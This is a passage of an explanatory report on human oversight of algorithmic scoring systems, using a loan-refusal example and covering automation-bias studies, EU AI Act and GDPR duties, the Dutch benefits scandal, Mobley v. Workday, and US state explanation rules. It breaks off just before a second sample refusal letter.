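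An older experiment shows how reviewers can add unfairness of their own. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people on a crowdworking site to estimate the chance that a defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Each person assessed 25 real defendants, for a total of 13,850 predictions, and about half of the participants saw a risk score. Every prediction earned a reward of

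1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 otherwise. Always answering 50% would earn 0.75. Participants without the score averaged 0.756, those with it averaged 0.786, and the score alone would have earned 0.807. The rate of false alarms fell from 17.7% to 14.8% with the score, but it was 10.1% for the score alone. Both meta-analyses later found the same order. Participants were also poor judges of their own work: the more confident they were, the worse they had done.

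Participants used the score differently for black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the estimate of people who hadn't seen it, seeing it raised participants' predictions 68% of the way to the score for black defendants and 54% for white ones. Participants also went above the score in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white ones. Double counting seems to be part of the reason. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with many earlier convictions, which the score already included, and black defendants had more convictions on average.

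These participants were not judges, so the effect sizes may not transfer to a courtroom. But a loan officer could easily make the same mistake. If an applicant's score of 52 already includes a ten-point penalty for one late payment, an officer who refuses the loan because of that payment counts it twice. An attribution on the screen might help if it made clear that the score already includes the penalty.

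### Remedies at the reviewer's desk

*Judging before seeing the output.* The lender could hide the score until the officer has recorded a provisional decision. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. It is less clear that this improves their decisions, because people may then cling to their own worse judgement. In the experiment by Green and Chen, 58 participants said they had made their own estimate before considering the score, and 79 said they had started from the score. Both groups earned 0.79 on average, but the comparison is weak because participants chose their own strategies. For the lender, the best argument for hiding the score at first is that an officer who hasn't read the file can't notice what is missing from it.

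*Showing uncertainty.* A system can report how sure it is, as a number or in words. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which expressing uncertainty in words reduced over-reliance. The 2024 meta-analysis, however, found no significant effect from showing confidence. Showing uncertainty also would not reveal the error in the running example, because the formula may be very reliable for people with one late payment, but this applicant may not be one of them.

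*Sending only selected cases.* Sending reviewers only the cases most likely to be wrong can reduce errors without requiring better reviewers. Suppose the lender can pick out 300 of the 1,000 applications that together contain 60 of the 80 errors. The reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions now corrects 24 errors and adds 12, leaving 68 in total instead of the 94 left after reviewing every application. A related method, learning to defer, trains the system to hand over the cases that a person is likely to judge better. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for checking compliance with the EU AI Act, lists this method among the design choices against automation bias, along with interfaces that deliberately slow people down.

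The experiments give this approach some support. In the 2026 meta-analysis, studies in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two performed better alone. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was not significant. Selecting cases also has drawbacks. Nobody reviews the other 700 applications, which contain 20 errors, and officers who know that a case is suspicious may overturn more decisions. If their overturn rate on the selected cases rose to 10%, they would add 24 errors, as many as they corrected.

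*Seeded test cases.* Green wants officers tested before launch. The lender can continue the test in daily work by mixing in files with known answers, some with errors and some without. Measuring both rates in the formula above takes many such files. If an officer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%, so the lender couldn't tell whether it exceeds 57.5%. If the officer catches 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. Pooling the results of several officers narrows the range sooner but hides differences between them.

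Officers can also learn from seeded cases whether they were right, which they rarely find out otherwise. Participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that without such feedback they couldn't judge their own performance or the AI's.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites findings that suggest AI support helps physicians more when they also learn how such systems work. General warnings are probably not enough, since the professionals in Italy and Germany received an explicit one and followed the discriminatory model anyway. They asked for guidance on when to override it. For a loan officer, brief guidance could be to refer a case if the bank can't confirm a late payment or if the file contains income that the formula didn't count, but not merely because the applicant seems reliable.

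*Lower caseloads.* Giving reviewers more time should help, because people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort and defer to the algorithm more when checking is hard. This evidence is indirect, and extra time does little for reviewers who have no means of checking. The lender can lower the caseload without hiring anyone by having officers review only selected cases, which in the earlier example gave them 16 minutes per file instead of 2.4.

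### Three months of reviewing

Most of these experiments last an hour or less, while an officer reviews files for years. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant had behaved. There were 2,493 interactions, far too many for the tutors to check as they happened.

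The workload was manageable and the tutors had plenty of freedom, but they came to find the reviewing "tiring", "boring" and "tedious". They also couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and for the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. One tutor said the work took time "for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students.

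In week nine, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints. Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and several liked the sense of community from sharing. Seven also reported feeling greater mastery. The tutors still doubted whether their reviews made a difference, and Faas and colleagues think no interface can remove those doubts unless the feedback regularly changes the system.

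Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. That makes the work more rewarding, but a reviewer who learns the subject from a system gradually loses the independent judgment needed to find its faults. A new loan officer who learns from the formula's scores what a good applicant looks like would have the same problem.

The study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found, and they used the new software for only about three weeks. Its most useful finding is that the tutors had no common standard for what counted as a mistake. One noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Software can show reviewers where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that somebody in charge has to decide what the system ought to do. Otherwise, whoever reviews a case makes that decision. For example, if one loan officer refers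 every disputed late payment and another refers only those more than thirty days late, the lender can't say which of them is making errors until it has chosen a rule.

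## Deploying institutions: appointing and equipping the overseers

The deploying institution has to decide whether to use a system. If it does use one, it has to appoint overseers, equip them for the job, give them somewhere to take problems, keep records, and be able to stop the system. For example, a lender has to decide which disputed late payments to look into, how many files each loan officer reviews in a day, and whether to use the formula at all, because an officer can't decide these things alone.

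The EU AI Act will make many of these tasks legal duties for institutions that use "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the loan formula, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the regulation's recitals, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The recitals also describe a grace period under which a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

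### Deciding whether to use the system

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some institutions to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that buys a hiring tool usually doesn't have to do this.

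The lender would have to describe how the formula fits into its lending, and how long and how often it will use it. It would also have to name the groups the formula is likely to affect, such as people with short credit histories, and the specific harms they risk, such as a refusal based on a false record. It would have to explain how human oversight will work and what it will do if those harms occur, including who is in charge and how people can complain. The lender would then send the results to the supervisory authority and update the assessment when something changes.

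The lender could complete all six parts without arguing that it needs the formula. Article 27 requires it to notify the authority but not to wait for approval. Green would also require a justification for using the algorithm and evidence that the oversight works. National law might close some of this gap for public bodies, since *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, which member states may exceed. The lender could also add a seventh part that compares the formula with officers deciding alone and states in advance what result would make it drop the formula.

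### Dividing the work

The fullest guidance on who should do what comes from the Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. In the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, a product manager defines what the system must do, including what explanations it must provide, and looks after it until the organisation retires it. The development team collects the data, builds and tests the model, and extracts explanations from it. "Implementers", such as loan officers, weigh the output and its explanation alongside other evidence. Compliance staff check that this work follows the law and internal rules, and may have to explain a decision to someone who complains. Senior managers have overall responsibility. In a small organisation, one person may hold several of these roles.

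The product manager will probably assure compliance staff and senior managers that the explanations are good enough. This assurance is weak evidence, because the product manager has probably spent months on the system and wants it to succeed. A senior manager at the lender could instead pick ten refusal letters at random and ask someone outside the team to recalculate the reasons.

The guidance's six types of explanation give these people a checklist. Leslie and Briggs describe what each type covers, and the lender might divide the work like this:

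| Type | What the lender has to be able to show | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why 44 points led to a refusal, in plain words | Developers and loan officer |
| Responsibility | Who built the formula, who set the pass mark and who reviews a refusal | Product manager |
| Data | Which records the formula used for this applicant, and which past loans set the weights | Developers |
| Fairness | Refusal rates by group, and whether similar applicants got similar results | Compliance staff |
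| Safety and performance | How often people default at each score, and how the lender checks this | Developers |
| Impact | What a refusal can do to an applicant, and how the lender monitors it | Product manager |

If a person played a meaningful part in the decision, the applicant should also learn how and why that person reached their judgement. For example, an officer may have let the refusal stand because the bank confirmed the late payment by phone. Explanation software cannot supply that reason, so the officer has to write it down.

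All this concerns explaining decisions. It doesn't settle who may override the formula or switch it off.

### Competence, authority and time

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, meaning the developer, to deliver a high-risk system in a form that people can effectively oversee. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a loan officer, they might mean the following:

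| Ability | What the officer needs |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when something is wrong | A list of known weak spots, such as banks that have reported false late payments |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Practice on files with planted errors, and the results |
| Interpret the output correctly | The shares, the reference applicant behind them, and a note that 44 already includes the ten-point penalty |
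| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority to change the decision |
| Intervene or stop the system | A way to hold letters, and a rule on when to use it |

At this lender, officers can refer a refusal but can't reverse it, so they lack the fourth ability. The lender would have to let them approve loans themselves or make the credit manager an overseer too. The second ability is also modest, since the professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues followed a discriminatory model despite a warning.

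Article 26 of the Act requires the deploying institution to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which the 2026 regulation softened. Under that rule, institutions must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A lender that relied on the general rule when training its overseers could therefore still break Article 26.

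AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives more practical advice in its non-binding guide to human oversight, which divides the tasks between the provider and the institution. The provider supplies manuals, a screen for monitoring the system and the means to interrupt it. The institution tests the system before accepting it, adapts the oversight procedures to its own structure, trains its staff and checks what they have learned, especially when a new version arrives.

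AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. In one hypothetical example, a system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right amount. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because an error planted in live work could become a real one. A lender that wants to mix planted files into daily reviews therefore has to make sure the files involve no real applicant and can't trigger a payment or a letter.

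Neither the article nor the guide specifies how much time an overseer should have, unless "support" includes it. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. At this lender, officers would then have 2.4 minutes per application, too little to call a bank even if they were competent, trained and fully authorised. The lender should write the number of minutes per application into the procedure, and reduce the number of files if it can't provide that time.

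### Where an overseer can take a problem

The credit manager's time is limited too. Suppose officers review 300 refusals a day and refer a tenth of them to the manager. At 15 minutes each, the 30 referrals take seven and a half hours, so a manager with other duties will fall behind. If a refusal goes out automatically after two days without a decision, the officer's referral has achieved nothing. If the letter waits until someone decides, the backlog becomes visible and the lender has a reason to add staff.

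Officers also need a second way to report problems that bypasses the credit manager, who may have caused them. An officer who thinks that the pass mark is too high, or that the manager rejects referrals without reading them, should be able to go to the compliance officer. Whoever receives the report should have to answer it in writing by a fixed date.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. The authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and settled the final amount later. From 2013, it used a "risk classification model" to find claims likely to be wrong. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims and gave each claim a risk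 score, and officials reviewed the riskiest claims by hand.

So there was a human in the loop, but the officials knew only that the system had rated a family as a risk, not why. Nothing they were given showed that the model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch national, a practice that the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. With no particular fact to check, they had to look through the whole file for something wrong.

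The authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, was often enough to cost them the benefit for a whole year. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no clear answer, and some who requested their files received largely blacked-out pages.

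The model caused only part of this. A special team also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers. The all-or-nothing rule came from officials' reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. Better explanations of the scores would not have changed the investigations or the rule. They could have exposed the use of nationality earlier, but caseworkers who saw it might still have followed the scores, so compliance staff needed the list of factors at least as much as caseworkers did.

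In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the authority's benefits department, also warned that it had acted wrongly towards the customers of one childminding agency and advised it to compensate them. Managers didn't follow the advice, and parliament learned of her memo only in 2020. Palmen had the competence to see the problem and a way to report it, but the managers could ignore her.

### The moral crumple zone

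When a system like this fails, the easiest person to blame is the official who handled the file. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator closest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

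One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that it was closed. The light showed only whether the system had sent the command to close the valve. Blame fell heavily on the operators, though other people had designed the panel.

A loan officer could be in the same position. Suppose the officer's screen shows "1 late payment" without a date or source, the officer confirms the refusal after two minutes, and the payment turns out to have been on time. The lender could truthfully say that a trained employee had reviewed the case. Some official guidance makes this easier. AESIA's advice on automation bias places final responsibility for a decision on the people who interact with the system, though elsewhere the guide names people responsible for the system at both the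 provider and the institution using it. Final responsibility may be fair for the official in AESIA's aid example, who sets the amount, but it is unfair for a loan officer who can only refer the case to someone else.

To prevent this, the lender can record before launch who controls each part of the decision. The developer is responsible for the ten-point penalty, the credit manager for the pass mark and the caseload, and the bank for the accuracy of its report. The officer is responsible for checking what the screen and the available time allow. After a mistake, investigators should first establish what the officer could see and do. Sterz and colleagues include both among their conditions for effective oversight. An officer who had 16 minutes and ignored a letter from the bank in the file would still deserve blame.

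### Records and the people in them

An investigation like that depends on records. Article 26 requires institutions to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires. Six months could easily be too short for a loan, since an applicant refused in January might discover the false late payment only in September, when applying elsewhere.

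AESIA advises recording both what the system proposed and what the person decided. This reveals overrides, but if both entries read "refuse", the record doesn't show whether the loan officer called the bank or clicked without looking. The lender should also store the version of the formula, what the screen showed and what the officer checked.

More detailed records also contain more information about the officer. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) studied how such record-keeping affects organisations. They build on the computer scientist Philip Agre's idea that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it, and people then adapt their behaviour to the tracking. In their example, employers began logging entry badges to track office attendance, and some employees badged in and promptly left. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two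 hours.

In a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Some reported that staff had become more careful. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and 47 said that their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and had experience in software development, so the figures may not carry over to caseworkers. Still, the responses show that a complete set of records can be misleading.

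At the lender, the manager will be most tempted to track each officer's referral rate. If the manager questions whoever refers the most files, the others will learn to confirm refusals. The log will then show very few referrals, just as it would if the formula made very few mistakes. The lender can reduce this risk by requiring the same short note for a confirmation as for a referral, and by judging officers on files with known answers instead of on how often they disagree with the formula. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies limiting how far they use such records to monitor workers.

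Keeping less information also has drawbacks. They mention a police face recognition system that deleted the images of people it didn't recognise, to protect their privacy. This later made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. The lender faces a similar choice about refused applicants, because if it deletes their files, it can't compare refusal rates between groups.

### Being ready to stop

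Under Article 26, an institution must suspend a system and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay if it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. AESIA adds that there should be a way to switch the system off immediately and a continuity plan for the work that depends on it.

The first is hard to use without the second. If a decision without the formula takes 30 minutes, the ten officers can make 160 a day, leaving 1,840 of the 2,000 applications undecided on the first day alone. A manager who expects that backlog will look for reasons to keep the formula running.

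A partial stop is easier to order. If the suspicion concerns late payments reported by one bank, the lender can hold only the refusals that depend on them. If there are 40 of these a day, at half an hour each, they take 1,200 minutes, a quarter of the officers' time. The lender should decide beforehand what triggers the stop, for example three confirmed false records from the same bank within a week, and name the person who must order it and a deputy to act in their absence.

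### When the institution buys the system

Many institutions buy their systems, so the people who can explain the model work for another company. Under the ICO's guidance, the buyer is still primarily responsible for making sure that the system can produce an explanation for the person concerned. The buyer should also get enough training and support from the vendor for its staff to understand the model. If an off-the-shelf product has no built-in explanations, the buyer may need a second model to provide them. It then has to check how closely the second model matches the product, whose inner workings it can't inspect.

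How much a buyer can find out on its own depends on its access. Suppose the lender bought the loan formula without seeing the weights, but can submit test applicants and read their scores.

| Test applicant | Income | Debt | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 7 | 1 | 44 |
| More income | 33 | 7 | 1 | 45.5 |
| More debt | 32 | 8 | 1 | 42 |
| No late payment | 32 | 7 | 0 | 54 |

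The differences from the first row are the three weights, 1.5, −2 and −10, and the starting value of 20 follows from them. Four tests are enough only because the formula is a simple sum. A complex model, or a product that returned only "approve" or "refuse", would need far more. Testing can't reveal why the penalty is ten points, because only the vendor knows which past loans it came from.

The lender therefore has to get the rest by contract, preferably before it pays. It needs the right to run such tests, notice of every change to the weights, access to old versions for as long as applicants can complain, and the reference applicant used to calculate any shares the vendor supplies. It should also ask for the forced-error mode, which AESIA expects the provider to build. A clause on who pays damages helps the two companies but does not give the applicant an explanation.

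Contracts don't settle what the vendor owes to the people its product screens. The leading American case on this is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Job applicants are suing Workday, a vendor of human resources software, over rejections by employers that used its screening software. They allege that the software discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability.

The federal court in California didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency. But it found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which could make the company their agent (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). Such an agent counts as an "employer" under three federal discrimination laws, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. The law firm Seyfarth writes in *EEOC-Initiated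 Litigation* (2026) that the court acted partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday replied that its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

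The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed a collective action over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective and reject wider class actions, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that two different companies had built the three features at issue, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the members of the collective. The class-action hearing is set for March 2027, according to a 2026 news report by Dayton's BIN 1340. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

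If Workday is right about how its customers use the product, neither side can fully explain a rejection alone. Workday knows how a feature compares a CV with a job advert, while the employer knows which features it switched on and what its recruiters did with the results. The rejected applicant may not know any of this, or even whether software scored the application. Smith Gambrell Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court ordered Workday to produce its customer list, but that list won't show what happened to one application. Each employer has to record that by storing the settings and the score with the application when it makes the decision. The lender would likewise have to store the vendor's version of the formula with its own pass mark, since the refusal depended on both.

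## Telling affected people why a decision was made

The lender's files may contain the score, the formula and the officer's notes, but they don't help the refused applicant until someone passes on the reasons. Lawyers in Europe argued for almost nine years about whether the law requires this.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Goodman and Flaxman predicted in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, first circulated in 2016, that it would let people ask for an explanation of any algorithmic decision that significantly affected them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*.

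A lender can describe how its system works before anyone applies, but it can explain a particular refusal only after making it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi accepted that the GDPR requires the general description, but found no binding duty to explain the refusal. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, and recitals guide interpretation without creating duties. The binding Article 22 lets people ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision, but doesn't mention an explanation. The European Parliament had wanted to include one in the article, but the negotiators left it out. Other articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the "envisaged consequences", but "envisaged" suggests a description given in advance.

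Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. An applicant who knows only that the lender considers income, debt and payment history can't tell that one late payment decided the outcome, and so has little to contest. The drafting history favours the narrow reading, but under that reading people would have to challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

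### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check. Dun & Bradstreet had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court claiming that anything more was a trade secret.

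In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, although the company had given her nothing new. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert, who thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers.

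The Vienna court had reason to worry that explanations couldn't be checked, because the information CK received showed that her credit standing was very good, while the phone company had acted on a profile that showed the opposite. If nobody could verify an explanation, a company could give a false one.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The court used recital 71 to interpret the binding text. Like Selbst and Powles, it relied mainly on the purpose of the right, which is to help people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it effectively.

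The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can tell which data it used and how. This applies even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give CK a counterfactual explanation, telling them how far different data would have changed the result.

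A lender should be careful with that suggestion, because a letter that said only "repay 3,000 euros" would leave out other data the lender used and would probably fail. The word "actually" also makes the explanation's fidelity to the model a legal matter. A lender whose software reports reasons the model did not use has not explained the principles it actually applied, however clear the letter is.

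Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't decide alone what to withhold. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's law had denied access, as a rule, whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the competing interests have to be weighed case by case. Under the Court's approach, an authority or court can check an explanation that the company wants to keep secret, but the person has to trust that check and may wait a long time for it.

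The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. When loan officers review refusals, an applicant can rely on the right only if the review has little influence on the decision. The applicant also has to ask for an explanation, and the lender normally has a month to reply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions an institution bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. Affected people can ask the deploying institution to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR still governs fully automated refusals.

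For the loan, explaining the "role of the system" would include saying that an officer reviewed the file but could not reverse the refusal. Explaining only the score would leave that out.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date seems not to have changed. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying stand-alone systems as high-risk were postponed to 2 December 2027, so an applicant probably could not enforce it before then. A borrower may not need Article 86, because the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives people a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment. National laws implementing that directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

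### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not they use a computer to decide. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, the notice must either give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. A statement that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score, such as "you scored 44 and needed 50", isn't enough on its own.

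If the lender based the refusal on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. For someone whose report wrongly lists a late payment, this information may be more useful than the reasons for the refusal.

Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons, such as "Length of employment", with boxes for lenders to tick. The form makes notices cheap to produce and easy to compare, but a ticked box doesn't identify the record on which the reason is based.

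### Colorado's new law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) extends the duty to explain well beyond credit. It covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits in which an automated output plays more than a trivial part and affects the outcome. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

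Before using such a system, an institution must give notice, which can be a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against the person, the institution has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to find out which system was used and the kinds and sources of data involved, how to correct wrong data, and how to request a review by a person with authority to change the result. The institution has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

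The right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant could therefore have the record of the late payment corrected, but could not demand a correction to the score of 44. The applicant could get the loan only if the lender reconsidered the application.

The act doesn't expressly require the reasons for a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed in August, would add that requirement. An institution would have to give the main reasons specifically. If one of them was a score, it would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If missing information caused the refusal, it would have to name what was missing, which would help people without a credit history whom an online form turns away before anyone calculates a score. Institutions would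 also have to write in the language they normally use with the person, avoid jargon, and send the notice through two channels if available.

An institution that can't accurately explain the main reasons for a decision would not comply. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers in Colorado could not use a tool whose vendor can't supply those reasons.

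A lender that already sends the federal credit notice does not have to send a second one, provided the notice also includes the instructions and rights that Colorado requires. AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, welcomed the draft's standards for when a federal notice is enough.

Other business groups object to the detail. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that tracing every data source by name is unworkable and asks for categories instead, such as "consumer reporting agencies". A category wouldn't tell the refused applicant whom to call about the late payment. Crenshaw's fallback, naming only the direct supplier of the data, seems a better compromise because that supplier can usually say where the record came from.

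Crenshaw also warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. Four applicants with suitably different files could deduce the loan formula by comparing their scores, just as a buyer could with test applicants.

Consumer groups want stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified for them at the hearing on 26 October 2026. In Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, filed two days earlier, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that a right to review is of little use unless people can identify the grounds for the decision and investigate what may be wrong.

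The rules were still a draft at that hearing, and the attorney general has to adopt a final version by 1 January. According to Crenshaw, the office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a refused applicant can't sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give institutions 60 days to fix a fixable violation.

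Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and in May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that the lawsuit could delay the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended. But the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), published on 20 November, both give 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

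### California's privacy regulations

California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer systems. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, and only where the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The lender's officers do not meet this test because they can only refer cases upwards. However, California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, so it may not apply to the loan file.

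Where the regulations apply, people learn more in advance than they do in Colorado. The business must tell them, by the time it collects their data, what kinds of data affect the output, what part a human plays, and what happens if they opt out of the automated process. After a decision, they can request the output and an explanation of how the system produced it and how the business used it. The business must generally offer either the opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

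| Law | When the person hears | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | General information when the company collects the data, an explanation on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, after the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | Usually within 30 days of a complete application | Specific main reasons, sometimes only on request |
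| Colorado | Notice before use, then within 30 days of an adverse outcome | The decision, the system's role and their rights; the main reasons under the draft rules |
| California | Notice by the time of data collection, the rest on request | The output, how the system produced it and how the business used it |

### Two refusal letters

A lender could follow the American sample form closely and still leave the applicant with very little. Without the standard legal notices, such a letter might read:

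> Dear applicant,
>
> We are unable to approve your application for credit. The principal reasons are:
>
> – Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
>
> – Income insufficient for amount of credit requested
>
> – Excessive obligations in relation to income
>
> You may contact customer services for further information.

Every reason is correct, and their order matches the comparison with the average applicant. But the applicant can't tell which payment the lender means, or whether correcting it would be enough. Someone who had always paid on time might assume that income was the real problem and give up.

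The lender could write this instead:

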